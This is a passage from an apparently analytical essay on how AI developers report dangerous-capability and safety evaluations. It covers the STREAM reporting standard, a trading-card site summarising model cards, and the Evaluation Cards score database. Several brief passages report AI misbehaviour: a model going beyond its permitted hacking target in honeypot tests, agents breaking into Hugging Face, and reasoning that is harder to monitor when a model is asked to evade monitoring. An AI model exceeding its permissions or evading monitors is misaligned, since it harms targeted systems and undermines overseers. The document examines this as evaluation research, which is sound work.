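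Under STREAM's elicitation criteria, a developer's report identifies the version of the model tested, the safeguards that were on, any attempts to get round them, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. Without these details, a reader can mistake a model's refusal for inability. Removing the safeguards doesn't always solve this, because the extra training used to remove them can also damage the model. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its model o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. Ideally, under STREAM, developers would test both versions.

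STREAM asks developers to report summary figures for their results, usually the average and the best score, with a margin of error and the number of runs. An average can hide one alarming run, and without a margin of error, readers may rank models on differences that are only noise. The report must also give results under other conditions, such as without tools, or say that there are none. This requirement makes it harder to publish only the results from the most flattering set-up.

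Under the criteria on human baselines, a developer should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and pay they had. A claim that a model is better than experts means little if the experts came from another field or had no reason to try. A developer with no human scores must explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with its predecessors is risky, because each may look just slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

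The last five criteria concern the developer's conclusions, and a report can meet them once for all its tests. The developer has to state what it concluded, which evidence mattered most, what would have changed its mind and whether it had told anyone so in advance. Otherwise readers tend to assume that the verdict follows from the scores, and in Anthropic's card it often didn't. The developer also has to forecast how performance might improve over the next few months, since users often find better ways to use a model after release. The last two criteria are whether staff disagreed about the results and how long they had to consider them before release, since a hurried verdict deserves less trust.

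### Grades, and details too dangerous to print

Each STREAM criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. A report earns one point if it meets the whole minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it meets the minimum but not most of the rest, and zero otherwise. For example, a developer that tested only an early snapshot of a model earns half a point for naming the snapshot and its safeguards, and the other half for estimating how the snapshot's ability differs from the released model's. Extra detail generally can't make up for a missing minimum requirement, so even quite an informative passage can score zero.

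McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. They include half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

Some of this information could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave it out without losing marks, but only if the report confirms that the developer gave the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them. A developer that only writes "omitted for security reasons" gets no credit. The public still has to trust what it can't see, but it no longer relies solely on the word of a company with a product to sell. The arrangement also depends on the outside body having enough time and expertise to check the details before vouching for them.

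Developers can usually reveal more of a sample question than they might think. McCaslin and colleagues show how to black out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps while leaving enough text to show the task's type and difficulty. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends printing one question with the hazardous parts removed.

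### One sentence, rewritten

Consider a card that says only: "The model scored 60% on a virology test." A version written to meet the criteria might read as follows. **Every figure and detail in it is invented.**

> This test measures whether a model can work out why an experiment with viruses failed. Such help would matter most to a small group with undergraduate biology and little money that was trying to make a known virus, because beginners often get stuck at this point. The test doesn't measure manual skill. We used all 200 questions. A question of average difficulty shows a failed culture of [virus removed] and asks which of five changes could explain it (answer: B and D). The model must select every correct option to score. Virologists at an outside institute wrote the questions, and two others checked the answers and dropped any question they disagreed on. We tested the final model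 with its refusal training removed. It answered every question, so we tried no jailbreaks, and we believe it is as capable as the released version. It had one attempt per question, 30,000 tokens, no web access, a temperature of 1 and the prompt printed in the appendix. Over ten full runs it averaged 60% (95% confidence interval 54–66%). We also give the best run, 64%, because rare successes matter here. With web search the average was 66%. The released version refused 150 questions and scored 15%. Twenty-four virologists with doctorates, whom we found through two professional societies, averaged 38% (95% confidence interval 32–44%) on questions in their own fields. They could search the web but not use AI. They had 30 minutes per question, typically took 12, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 25%, the average for biology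 students, would rule out this skill, and that anything higher would call for a laboratory trial with novices. That trial (page 40) is the main reason we are applying our stronger safeguards. We would not have applied them if the novices had gained nothing from the model. We expect better tools to add about five points within six months, and our next model may reach our higher threshold. The safety team had 15 days to consider the results. One of its six members thought the trial too short, and the head of safety reviewed that objection before release.

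The 60% score is far above what specialists managed, although it sounds mediocre as an exam mark. The 15% is also accurate, but a ledger that copied it without the label would make the model look almost ignorant of virology. The long version takes several hundred words to report one score, but a card with ten such tests would need to state the threat, the general set-up and the conclusions only once.

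### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) uses STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also co-wrote STREAM. All three reports came out before the standard, so low marks don't mean that a company ignored it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports would presumably have scored worse.

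For most tests, two authors graded separately and wrote down their reasons, then met with a third to settle differences. Only one person did the first round of grading for Google's report. The authors sent their grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing the grades. Grading still required judgement, and the authors accept that others could reasonably grade some items differently.

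| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-proxy tests (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

Together, the reports met more of the criteria than any single report did. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google reported confidence intervals but not human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have improved its report by adopting the others' practices.

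Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, which is much more alarming than Google's chart. However, the new comparison favours Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch in a caption. Under STREAM, reports should declare mismatches of this kind.

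The same choice of format affected the comparison between o3 and the older o1. OpenAI used the easier version, on which both models scored 59%. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the apparent lack of progress may have come from the test. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not mentioning the difference. OpenAI did clearly explain its change to another test, ProtocolQA.

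No report met the other seven criteria, one of which was to include a sample question. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons without showing any, so readers couldn't tell whether the set tested recall or planning. Publishing one redacted question carries little risk of giving away secrets or letting test material leak into training data, though developers may fear either.

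None of the reports gave detailed elicitation conditions, either. They gave some basic information, but not enough for a reader to judge whether more effort would have produced a higher score. Developers may have security or commercial reasons for withholding these details. Reed and colleagues suggest treating them like other sensitive details, by having an outside body see everything and vouch for it.

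No developer reported what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it combined them to reach an overall judgment. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask them only to publish an indicative set of warning results in advance, which they could later revise. That seems a modest request, and meeting it would have helped with the disputes over Anthropic's later cards.

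It isn't clear whether any developer has since adopted STREAM. A card can follow parts of it without naming it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives the average expert score on the virology test and shows how a software change moved earlier models' results, both of which would count in its favor under STREAM. The snapshot and the CB-2 verdict would count against it. SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors work, says it follows a different standard, AEF-1, for its own assessments of models, but AEF-1 is meant for evaluators, so this is little evidence of what developers do. STREAM is voluntary, unlike the reporting duties in California's SB 53.

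### What other proposals document

STREAM is mostly about the test and less about the people who run it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) want reports to cover who the evaluators were, what access, time and money they had, how they were paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. They use "audit" to mean any formal evaluation of a model. A tester with a week and no access to the unsafeguarded model may well find less than one with two months and full access, even if both use the same questions.

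Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each feature 0, 1 or 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what they evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Only three reports mentioned selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those tended to discuss the people hired for human baselines. None specified what would make its findings obsolete, such as a substantial round of further training, which is a problem for a ledger that keeps old scores on display.

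*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all of a model's evaluations. The summary lists the languages and types of input tested, then each benchmark with its score, metric and prompting method, followed by safety results and outside risk assessments. The researchers filled one in for three models. For OLMo 2, the only safety score they found was an average over six datasets, which can't show whether the model's weakness is bias or toxicity. For Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, they found no safety scores in the documents they searched, so that part of each card reads "N.A".

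Those blanks may be the format's most useful feature, because readers notice them at once. But a table this short has no room for the experts' score or the threshold, so 60% in virology would have almost as little context there as in the original sentence. Dhar and colleagues say they still need to test the format with readers. Evaluation Cards, from EvalEval, is a different project with a similar name.

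None of this solves a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Even if a developer tests its own release carefully, a stranger can retrain the model and publish it with the old card attached. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety card that records where a model came from, including which other models supplied training data or feedback. The card also covers how the developer trained the model to behave safely, how the model responds to harmful requests, including disguised ones and those that build up over several turns, and how much effort it takes to strip out the safeguards. Benchmark scores are optional. Anyone who modifies the model is supposed to test it again and update the card.

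In January 2026, Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Almost all had a card, and the researchers counted 75.2% as having some safety information. That share is probably too high, because they searched for keywords that included ordinary words such as "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". Popular models did not have fuller safety documentation than less popular ones.

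The proposal still relies on developers to describe their own models honestly. Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure becomes harder if the card must also agree with the model's licence and usage policy. I doubt this helps much, since the same company usually writes all three. The outside audits their paper also recommends look more promising.

### A well-reported weak test

STREAM's main limit is that it judges only the quality of reporting. A report can comply even if its tests and conclusions are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to discover the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

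This choice is defensible, since nobody can criticise a test they know nothing about, but it assumes that someone competent will read the details. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that evaluators get more use out of them.

STREAM also does little to prevent omissions. Graders score only the tests that appear in a report, so a company could leave out a test with an unwelcome result and still get full marks for the others. Under the standard, developers should report other important evidence behind their conclusions, but an outsider would rarely know if something was missing. Graders also don't check that the human experts really took the test or that the developer really ran it ten times.

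Even a complete and honest report can describe a test that is a poor measure of the danger. In the invented virology test above, the model chooses the right explanation for a failed experiment, which is very different from carrying out an experiment. The invented card states this limitation. Stating it earns credit under STREAM but doesn't improve the test. An equally thorough report would have earned the same grade if the model had scored 95% instead of 60%.

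## A ledger copied from system cards: Free Systems' Model Cards

While STREAM calls for developers to write more about each test, the newsletter Free Systems tried to greatly shorten what they had already written. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) asked whether the most useful parts of a release's benchmarks, safety tests and caveats would fit on something the size of a Pokémon card. They published the results on 10 September 2026, a week after a rush of new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

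Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a website of trading cards, one for each model. In late November 2026 it listed 28 models from nine developers. Nine of the models were from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, and one or two each from Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI, Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Visitors can filter the cards by developer and compare one model with another.

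### The documents behind the cards

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, which total about 476,000 words, along with release pages and evaluation reports. At 250 words a minute, the cards alone would take about 32 hours to read.

Campsie and colleagues also give an average length of 30,700 words, but 476,000 words across 22 documents averages about 21,600. The likely explanation is that the total covers "model and system cards", while the average covers only "the system cards". They don't say how many of the 22 documents are system cards, but at that average there can be at most 15, because 16 would exceed the total. The rest must be much shorter, and are presumably the documents that developers still call model cards.

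The system cards in the collection average 30,700 words, but all of OpenAI's are shorter than that. Free Systems puts the longest of them, the card for OpenAI's September 2026 flagship model GPT-6 Astra, at 28,000 words. Anthropic's cards are the longest on average and probably raise the overall average.

The bigger obstacle to comparing models is that the documents serve different purposes. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers mostly report capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of quantitative tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI published no extensive model card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6, in August 2026.

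Campsie and colleagues don't blame developers for inventing their own tests, since the old ones often miss the risks that matter now. But two models can each come with long tables of results and have very few tests in common. For example, only one of the six rows in the alignment table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes scores for another developer's models. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a column in the table, but it is empty.

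Scores listed under the same test name can also come from different versions of the test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI used a subset that works offline and reported a score of 72.6% for Astra. OpenAI notes that it took the Claude scores from runs with the official settings, and that Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading in its own card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's 72.6% therefore isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's published figure. For another test, BenchCAD, OpenAI did print Claude scores that include Anthropic's modifications. OpenAI explains all this properly, but in footnotes, which are easily lost when someone copies a number into a table.

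### One entry: GPT-6 Astra

Astra's trading card starts with the rating "CAP 99", where "CAP" presumably stands for capability, and the tags "reasoning", "mathematics" and "agentic". It also lists a special ability, "Beyond the Ceiling". In a two-sentence description of the ability, Free Systems praises the model's mathematics and its skill at unfamiliar games but adds that it leaves much of the work unfinished in tests of business processes. This is a good summary, since OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is the best score in that row of its table but still far from full completion.

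The first score on the card is 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize foundation in which a model plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize also counts the model's actions and compares them with those of about 500 members of the public who played the games. The comparison figure for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

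ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra use memory features that OpenAI designed for it. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

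| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the highest of these twelve results. At the same effort setting, the Standard harness gave 54.8%, so changing the harness raised the score by 45 points. The effort setting made a large difference under the Standard harness but almost none under the other. The 99.9% run also cost less in computing, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

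The line with the score on the trading card reads "Interactive reasoning · human-relative efficiency". It describes what the test measures but doesn't name a harness. A note elsewhere on the card would help little, because people will compare cards by the large number.

OpenAI says in a footnote that it changed two settings for Astra, which scored 99.9%. A reader who sees only that score will conclude that Astra has finished the test. In the same table, Claude Opus 5 has 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, has 7.8%. The footnote applies to Astra alone, which suggests that the other two scores come from something like the Standard harness. Using 62.7% for Astra reduces its lead over Opus 5 from about 70 points to about 32.

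Astra is still twice as good on those terms, so knowing the condition is no reason to dismiss the result. But it does tell readers that much of the score depends on how the surrounding software handles memory, which matters to anyone who plans to run Astra in software without those features.

ARC Prize considers the two scores to measure different things and promises to show both, labeled, on its leaderboard. The 99.9% score is probably the better guide for someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's own tools, but it is the wrong number for comparing developers. OpenAI reasonably argues that its settings better match real-world performance, but the footnote doesn't give the lower score.

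A second claim also appears without its condition. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for actions on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize itself describes that result as specific to the Provider Adapter harness.

Astra's card omits the words "provider harness", though it had room for them. The label on the next score, "FrontierMath Tier 4 v2", does include a detail of this kind. The benchmark is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and readers can tell from the "v2" not to compare the score with results on the first version.

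### When a safety number loses its conditions

ARC-AGI-3 measures ability at puzzle games, so overrating a model on it does no harm, but readers can misread a safety number in the same way. OpenAI's launch page has an example. It reports failure rates from an internal benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with AutoReview, a safeguard that checks what an agent is about to do. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5% without any such safeguard.

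If a ledger keeper correctly copies Sol's 4.3% and Fable 5.1's 9.5%, Sol looks more than twice as safe. But Sol's figure was measured with AutoReview. Without it, Sol did more than twice as badly as Fable 5.1, which reverses the ranking.

OpenAI labels those two rows clearly. Its table is less clear about a test called "ExploitGym honeypot", listing 48.2% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra. This appears to be the test OpenAI describes at the top of the page, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task and might go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", a condition OpenAI states in the introduction but not in the table.

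OpenAI also added a caveat to the 0% after publication. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was first published on 3 September, and its change log lists substantial edits dated 9 September. The edits clarified how the honeypot test relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

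Anthropic has warned about this kind of fragility in safety tests generally. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company said results can shift with choices as minor as the arrangement of multiple-choice answers and recommended that developers document their test configurations.

### The least an entry should contain

These examples suggest eight details that should accompany any copied score.

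| Field | Astra's 99.9%, filled in | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Sol in ordinary ChatGPT chats differs slightly from Sol in the API |
| Test version | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set | OSWorld 2.0 has a full set and an offline subset |
| Harness | Provider Adapter | The Standard harness gives 54.8% at the same effort |
| Attempts | Best of six effort settings | On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four |
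| Safeguards | Not stated | AutoReview cuts Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% |
| Who ran the test | ARC Prize | Readers can't tell a developer's own result from an outsider's |
| Source page | ARC Prize's results page | OpenAI gives one FrontierMath score as 98% in its text and 97.6% in its table |
| Date | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI revised its Astra system card six days after publishing it |

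SRE-Bench, in the row on attempts, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. An attacker with plenty of time could make all four attempts, so a defender should worry about the 99.2% figure.

The source page can change who is listed as the tester in the row above it. Someone copying 99.9% from OpenAI's table would naturally list OpenAI, because OpenAI says there that it ran GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its API. Someone copying the same figure from ARC Prize would list ARC Prize, and would also see the 62.7% in the next column.

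Entries also need to show whether a higher or lower number is better. In OpenAI's alignment table, Astra has 0.0% on the honeypot test and 100.0% on the row below, "Impossible ExploitGym", and OpenAI apparently considers both results perfect.

STREAM already asks developers to report most of these details, along with much else. A ledger keeper can't supply what a developer left out, but can write "not stated" so that readers don't assume the conditions matched. The project *Evaluation Cards* asks developers for a similar list, including how the harness handles context, which is the difference between ARC Prize's two set-ups.

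Filled in, the eight fields take about thirty words. They wouldn't make two scores comparable, only let a reader see when they aren't.

### Missing models and old cards

Free Systems invites visitors to "discover gaps in their reporting", and its row of cards makes it easy to see when one developer has reported much less than another. A larger gap is harder to see, because a collection built from system cards will tend to leave out models that never got one. The set includes OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, but not GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same month without a system card. Free Systems may have just found o3 more interesting, and it also left out many models that do have cards.

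Ledger keepers also need to be careful with blanks in the source documents. OpenAI prints a dash for Fable 5.1 on ARC-AGI-3, which means only that OpenAI's table has no score for it. Recording that dash as "not reported by Anthropic" would blame Anthropic for a gap in OpenAI's table. The safest entry for a missing result lists the documents searched and the date of the search.

The collection also goes out of date quickly. In late November, the newest models on the site dated from September. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz lists all three among the new models in *AI #195*. The site's latest OpenAI card therefore described a model that already had a newer version.

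Free Systems calls the set a "First Edition" and has a waiting list for a printed deck. Editions suit trading cards, and a fixed set with a clear date is less misleading than a page that looks current but isn't. But nobody can correct a printed card once it has been sold, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised system cards within a week of publishing them. Each printed card should at least give the exact date of its source document, because "Sep 2026", the date listed for Astra, fits both the original system card and the revised one.

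### Recording safeguards instead of scores

The *LLM Safety Mechanisms Explorer*, one developer's project, avoids the problem of incomparable scores by recording which safety techniques each company says it uses. Companies describe similar techniques in different words, so the developer spent months building a common list of categories and merging those that overlapped. In an April 2026 copy, visitors could compare providers, see which stage of model development each technique applies to, and download the data.

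Software does much of the collecting. It searches the companies' documents for passages that match a technique, uses a language model to check each match, and assigns a confidence level. The site's developer was also labelling documents by hand to tune the system. The site links to the original documents so readers can check entries, and it takes corrections through GitHub, a site for sharing code.

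The confidence level concerns whether a document describes the technique, not whether the technique works. The site's filter calls it a "rating", which invites that misreading. A company that describes twenty weak safeguards will look better covered than one that describes five strong ones. The developer tries to add some evidence on effectiveness by linking techniques to outside research and to reported incidents in which they were insufficient.

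Sol's results show why neither a list of safeguards nor a list of scores is enough alone. A reader with only the safeguards could learn that OpenAI uses AutoReview, but not that it cut failures by about four-fifths on one test. Someone who saw only the 4.3% score wouldn't know that a separate system produced most of the improvement.

### Is a short card worth having?

The best argument for a short card is that hardly anyone will spend 32 hours reading the long ones. Most people would otherwise rely on the developer's advertising, such as the slogan "gemini who?", which Campsie and colleagues quote from Meta's launch of Muse Spark 1.3. A card with a few named tests and a note that the model leaves business tasks unfinished is more useful than that. It may also lead some readers to the original document, and it puts companies whose reports few people read, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI,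 alongside OpenAI.

A trading card has so little space that the choice of what to include can determine how safe a model looks. In a biological exercise described in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but that no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A trading card with only one of these results would look alarming if it gave the first and reassuring if it gave the second. Mowshowitz had room for both, as well as a long argument, which would not fit on a trading card, about whether Anthropic had judged another threshold correctly.

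Astra would pose the same problem. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its target in the honeypot test, but also that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. A summary built around scores will favour the first result, because it is a zero and the second takes a sentence to explain. That is a reason to keep some words on the card, as Free Systems does with its short descriptions, and to put the eight fields and a link to the source on the back.

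## A machine-readable ledger: Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards*, a website and paper of June 2026, covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. That is too many for anyone to check against their sources, as one careful reader could do with Free Systems' 28 cards. The project relies mostly on software to gather published scores, convert them to a common format, match different names for the same model or test, and flag missing information. The body of the paper gives the number of results as 101,955, presumably because the database grew while the researchers were writing.

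The project comes from a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

### One record from source to display

The scores come from a sister project, Every Eval Ever (EEE), which is both a file format for test results and a shared database of them. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that the database held more than 200,000 results by 4 May 2026, taken from papers, leaderboards and the logs of testing software. They estimate that rerunning all those tests with a mid-priced model would cost about $220,000, which is a good reason to copy existing results instead.

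Each EEE record covers one test run. It lists who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and whether a lower score is better. It can also include the model's answer to every question. Conversion programs fill in the records from the logs of three common testing tools, and contributors have written more converters for particular leaderboards.

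*Evaluation Cards* traces one record in detail. Writer, an AI company, tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Writer, marked "third party" | EEE |
| Testing software | Writer's own, version 0.3.0 | EEE |
| Question set | A copy of GPQA Diamond on Hugging Face | EEE |
| Score | 0.8434 accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 | EEE |
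| Date of test | 18 April 2026 | EEE |
| Generation settings | None in the printed record | EEE |
| Description of the test | 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Benchmark metadata |

The software first splits a record into single scores. Writer's record has only one score, but a record for GPT-4o in the same paper has five benchmark scores and their average. The software labels the average as a summary and leaves it out of rankings. It then looks up each model, benchmark and metric in a table of known names and keeps the original spelling beside the standard one.

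Next it attaches benchmark metadata from a project called Auto-BenchmarkCards, in which a language model describes each benchmark using its paper and dataset page, and a further step checks the facts. Two public catalogues supply model metadata, such as release dates and whether anyone can download the model. The merged data appears on pages for the model, the benchmark and the developer, and the software rebuilds the site daily.

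The merge introduces a small error even in this example. The attached description covers the full GPQA set, but Writer used the smaller Diamond subset. The score of 0.8434 matches 167 correct answers out of Diamond's 198 questions, and no number of correct answers out of the full set's 448 gives it. Someone who took both the score and the number of questions from this page would get the size of the test wrong.

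### Where the fields came from

The researchers wanted the list of fields to reflect existing advice. They screened 748 publications, kept 52 from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 recommendations about evaluating AI. Two reviewers independently classified each recommendation and agreed closely. The researchers then sorted the advice into five stages, from designing a test to publishing the results.

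Evaluation Cards turns only part of this advice into fields, 28 in all. It omits advice about pilot runs and changes made midway through a test, because published documents rarely show whether anyone followed it. This avoids a form full of permanently blank fields, but leaves the ledger with little information about how carefully anyone planned a test.

The researchers interviewed twelve evaluators, engineers and policy staff, mostly in North America, whom they found through their own contacts. The abstract gives the number of interviews as ten, but the methods section and a table of interviewees both give twelve. The interviews mainly shaped how the site presents the information. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a test, and all the policy staff wanted to know who had reported the score. The site therefore has a summary mode in plain language and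 a research mode with the technical details.

Only 18% of the 730 recommendations in the source papers concerned safety or resistance to abuse, while 78% concerned transparency and accountability.

### The four signals

Each signal is a simple calculation on the merged record.

*Reproducibility* depends on whether the record includes the settings needed to run the test again. The record must include the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum length of an answer. For agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task with tools, it must also include the harness, the plan and the limits. The software gives a warning if any required setting is missing. The printed record for Kimi K2 Thinking has no generation settings, so it would get a warning.

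This is a low bar, because the formula doesn't check for the prompt, the random seed or the hardware. The plain-language version of the warning, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", is therefore misleading. A developer that published its entire prompt but left out the temperature would still get this warning.

*Documentation completeness* is the average over the 28 fields:

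C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Each s is 1 if the field is filled and 0 if it is empty, though it can be a fraction if the field has several parts. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 26 filled fields and so scores 93%.

*Provenance and risk* covers who reported a result and which risks the benchmark relates to. A score counts as developer-only if every record of it comes from the model's developer. Writer's test of Moonshot's model, by contrast, is a third-party result. The risk labels come from an IBM catalogue through Auto-BenchmarkCards and describe the benchmark rather than the model's performance on it.

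*Score comparability* needs at least two reports for the same model, test and metric. The software raises a warning if

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

Evaluation Cards flags large differences between scores from different set-ups and from different reporters. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the website LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 84.7% and its competitor Artificial Analysis lists it at 98.9%. The result gets a warning because the scores differ by 14.2 percentage points. A gap like this doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. Batzner and colleagues cite an older model, LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge test with one harness and 48.8 with another. EEE keeps both scores and lists the harness used for each, which seems right.

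The 5% limit works poorly for safety scores, because small differences near the top of the scale can matter a lot. Anthropic's two harmlessness rates for Claude Fable 5.1, 94.67% and 99.53%, are less than 5 points apart, so the software would treat them as comparable, even though the model gave harmful answers about eleven times as often in the first set-up as in the second. The rule also doesn't account for chance, and on a test with a hundred questions a gap of five points is often noise.

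### What the researchers measured

Results for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Results for agentic tests always lacked the plan and the limits.

*Evaluation Cards* found 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6%. The paper treats this as a gap in what developers report, which is probably part of the explanation. But a setting disclosed in a developer's footnote can also get lost before it reaches the database, especially if the score comes from a leaderboard that lists only scores. I suspect the collection process as well, because the developers' average is 0.0% over 180 cases and one field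 is blank for every agentic test.

Of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. The paper reports that 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations with several reporters had a gap above the 5% limit. The share was 51.9% among the 181 cases where several organisations had scores on the same metric. The larger figure is the better guide to how often scores disagree, since presumably most of the 900 had no two scores that the software could compare. But 181 cases is a small number for a database this size, and some of the disagreements may be false, for reasons given below.

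The pages for single models and tests show the same pattern. GPT-5 had 213 results from 19 organisations, including 27 from OpenAI, and 202 of those 213 results lacked a required setting. For MMLU-Pro, 98% of 5,079 results lacked a required setting, and only 12 of the 401 models tested had scores from both their developer and an outsider.

### What completeness measures

The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields filled. The paper presents this as evidence that benchmark documentation is thin, but the low score may instead reflect the lack of a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark did not.

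The score therefore depends mostly on whether another project has already written up the benchmark. A benchmark with an excellent 40-page paper can score 11% if nobody has run the paper through the software. No benchmark can currently score above 93%, because two of the fields are empty for all 635.

A completeness score also provides no information about a model, because the software calculates it once for each benchmark. All 401 models on MMLU-Pro, from best to worst, have the same score of 93%. On a safety test, a model that resisted every attack would have the same completeness score as one that resisted none. The description in a filled field may still be poor, because Auto-BenchmarkCards checks whether its text is accurate but not whether it includes the most important facts.

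The researchers acknowledge the risk of safetywashing, their term for developers using high completeness as evidence of rigorous testing, so they give no grades or pass marks. That helps, but a high completeness percentage next to a model's name still looks like a grade.

### How much of it concerns safety

In the published breakdown of the database, safety benchmarks had results from developers alone in 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. The 0.8% is not the share of all results that concern safety, which the breakdown doesn't include.

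The true share of safety results is probably small. None of the 25 most-reported benchmarks in EEE is mainly a safety test, although RewardBench, which appears in two versions, includes a safety section. These 25 account for only about a quarter of all results, so safety tests could be more common among the rest.

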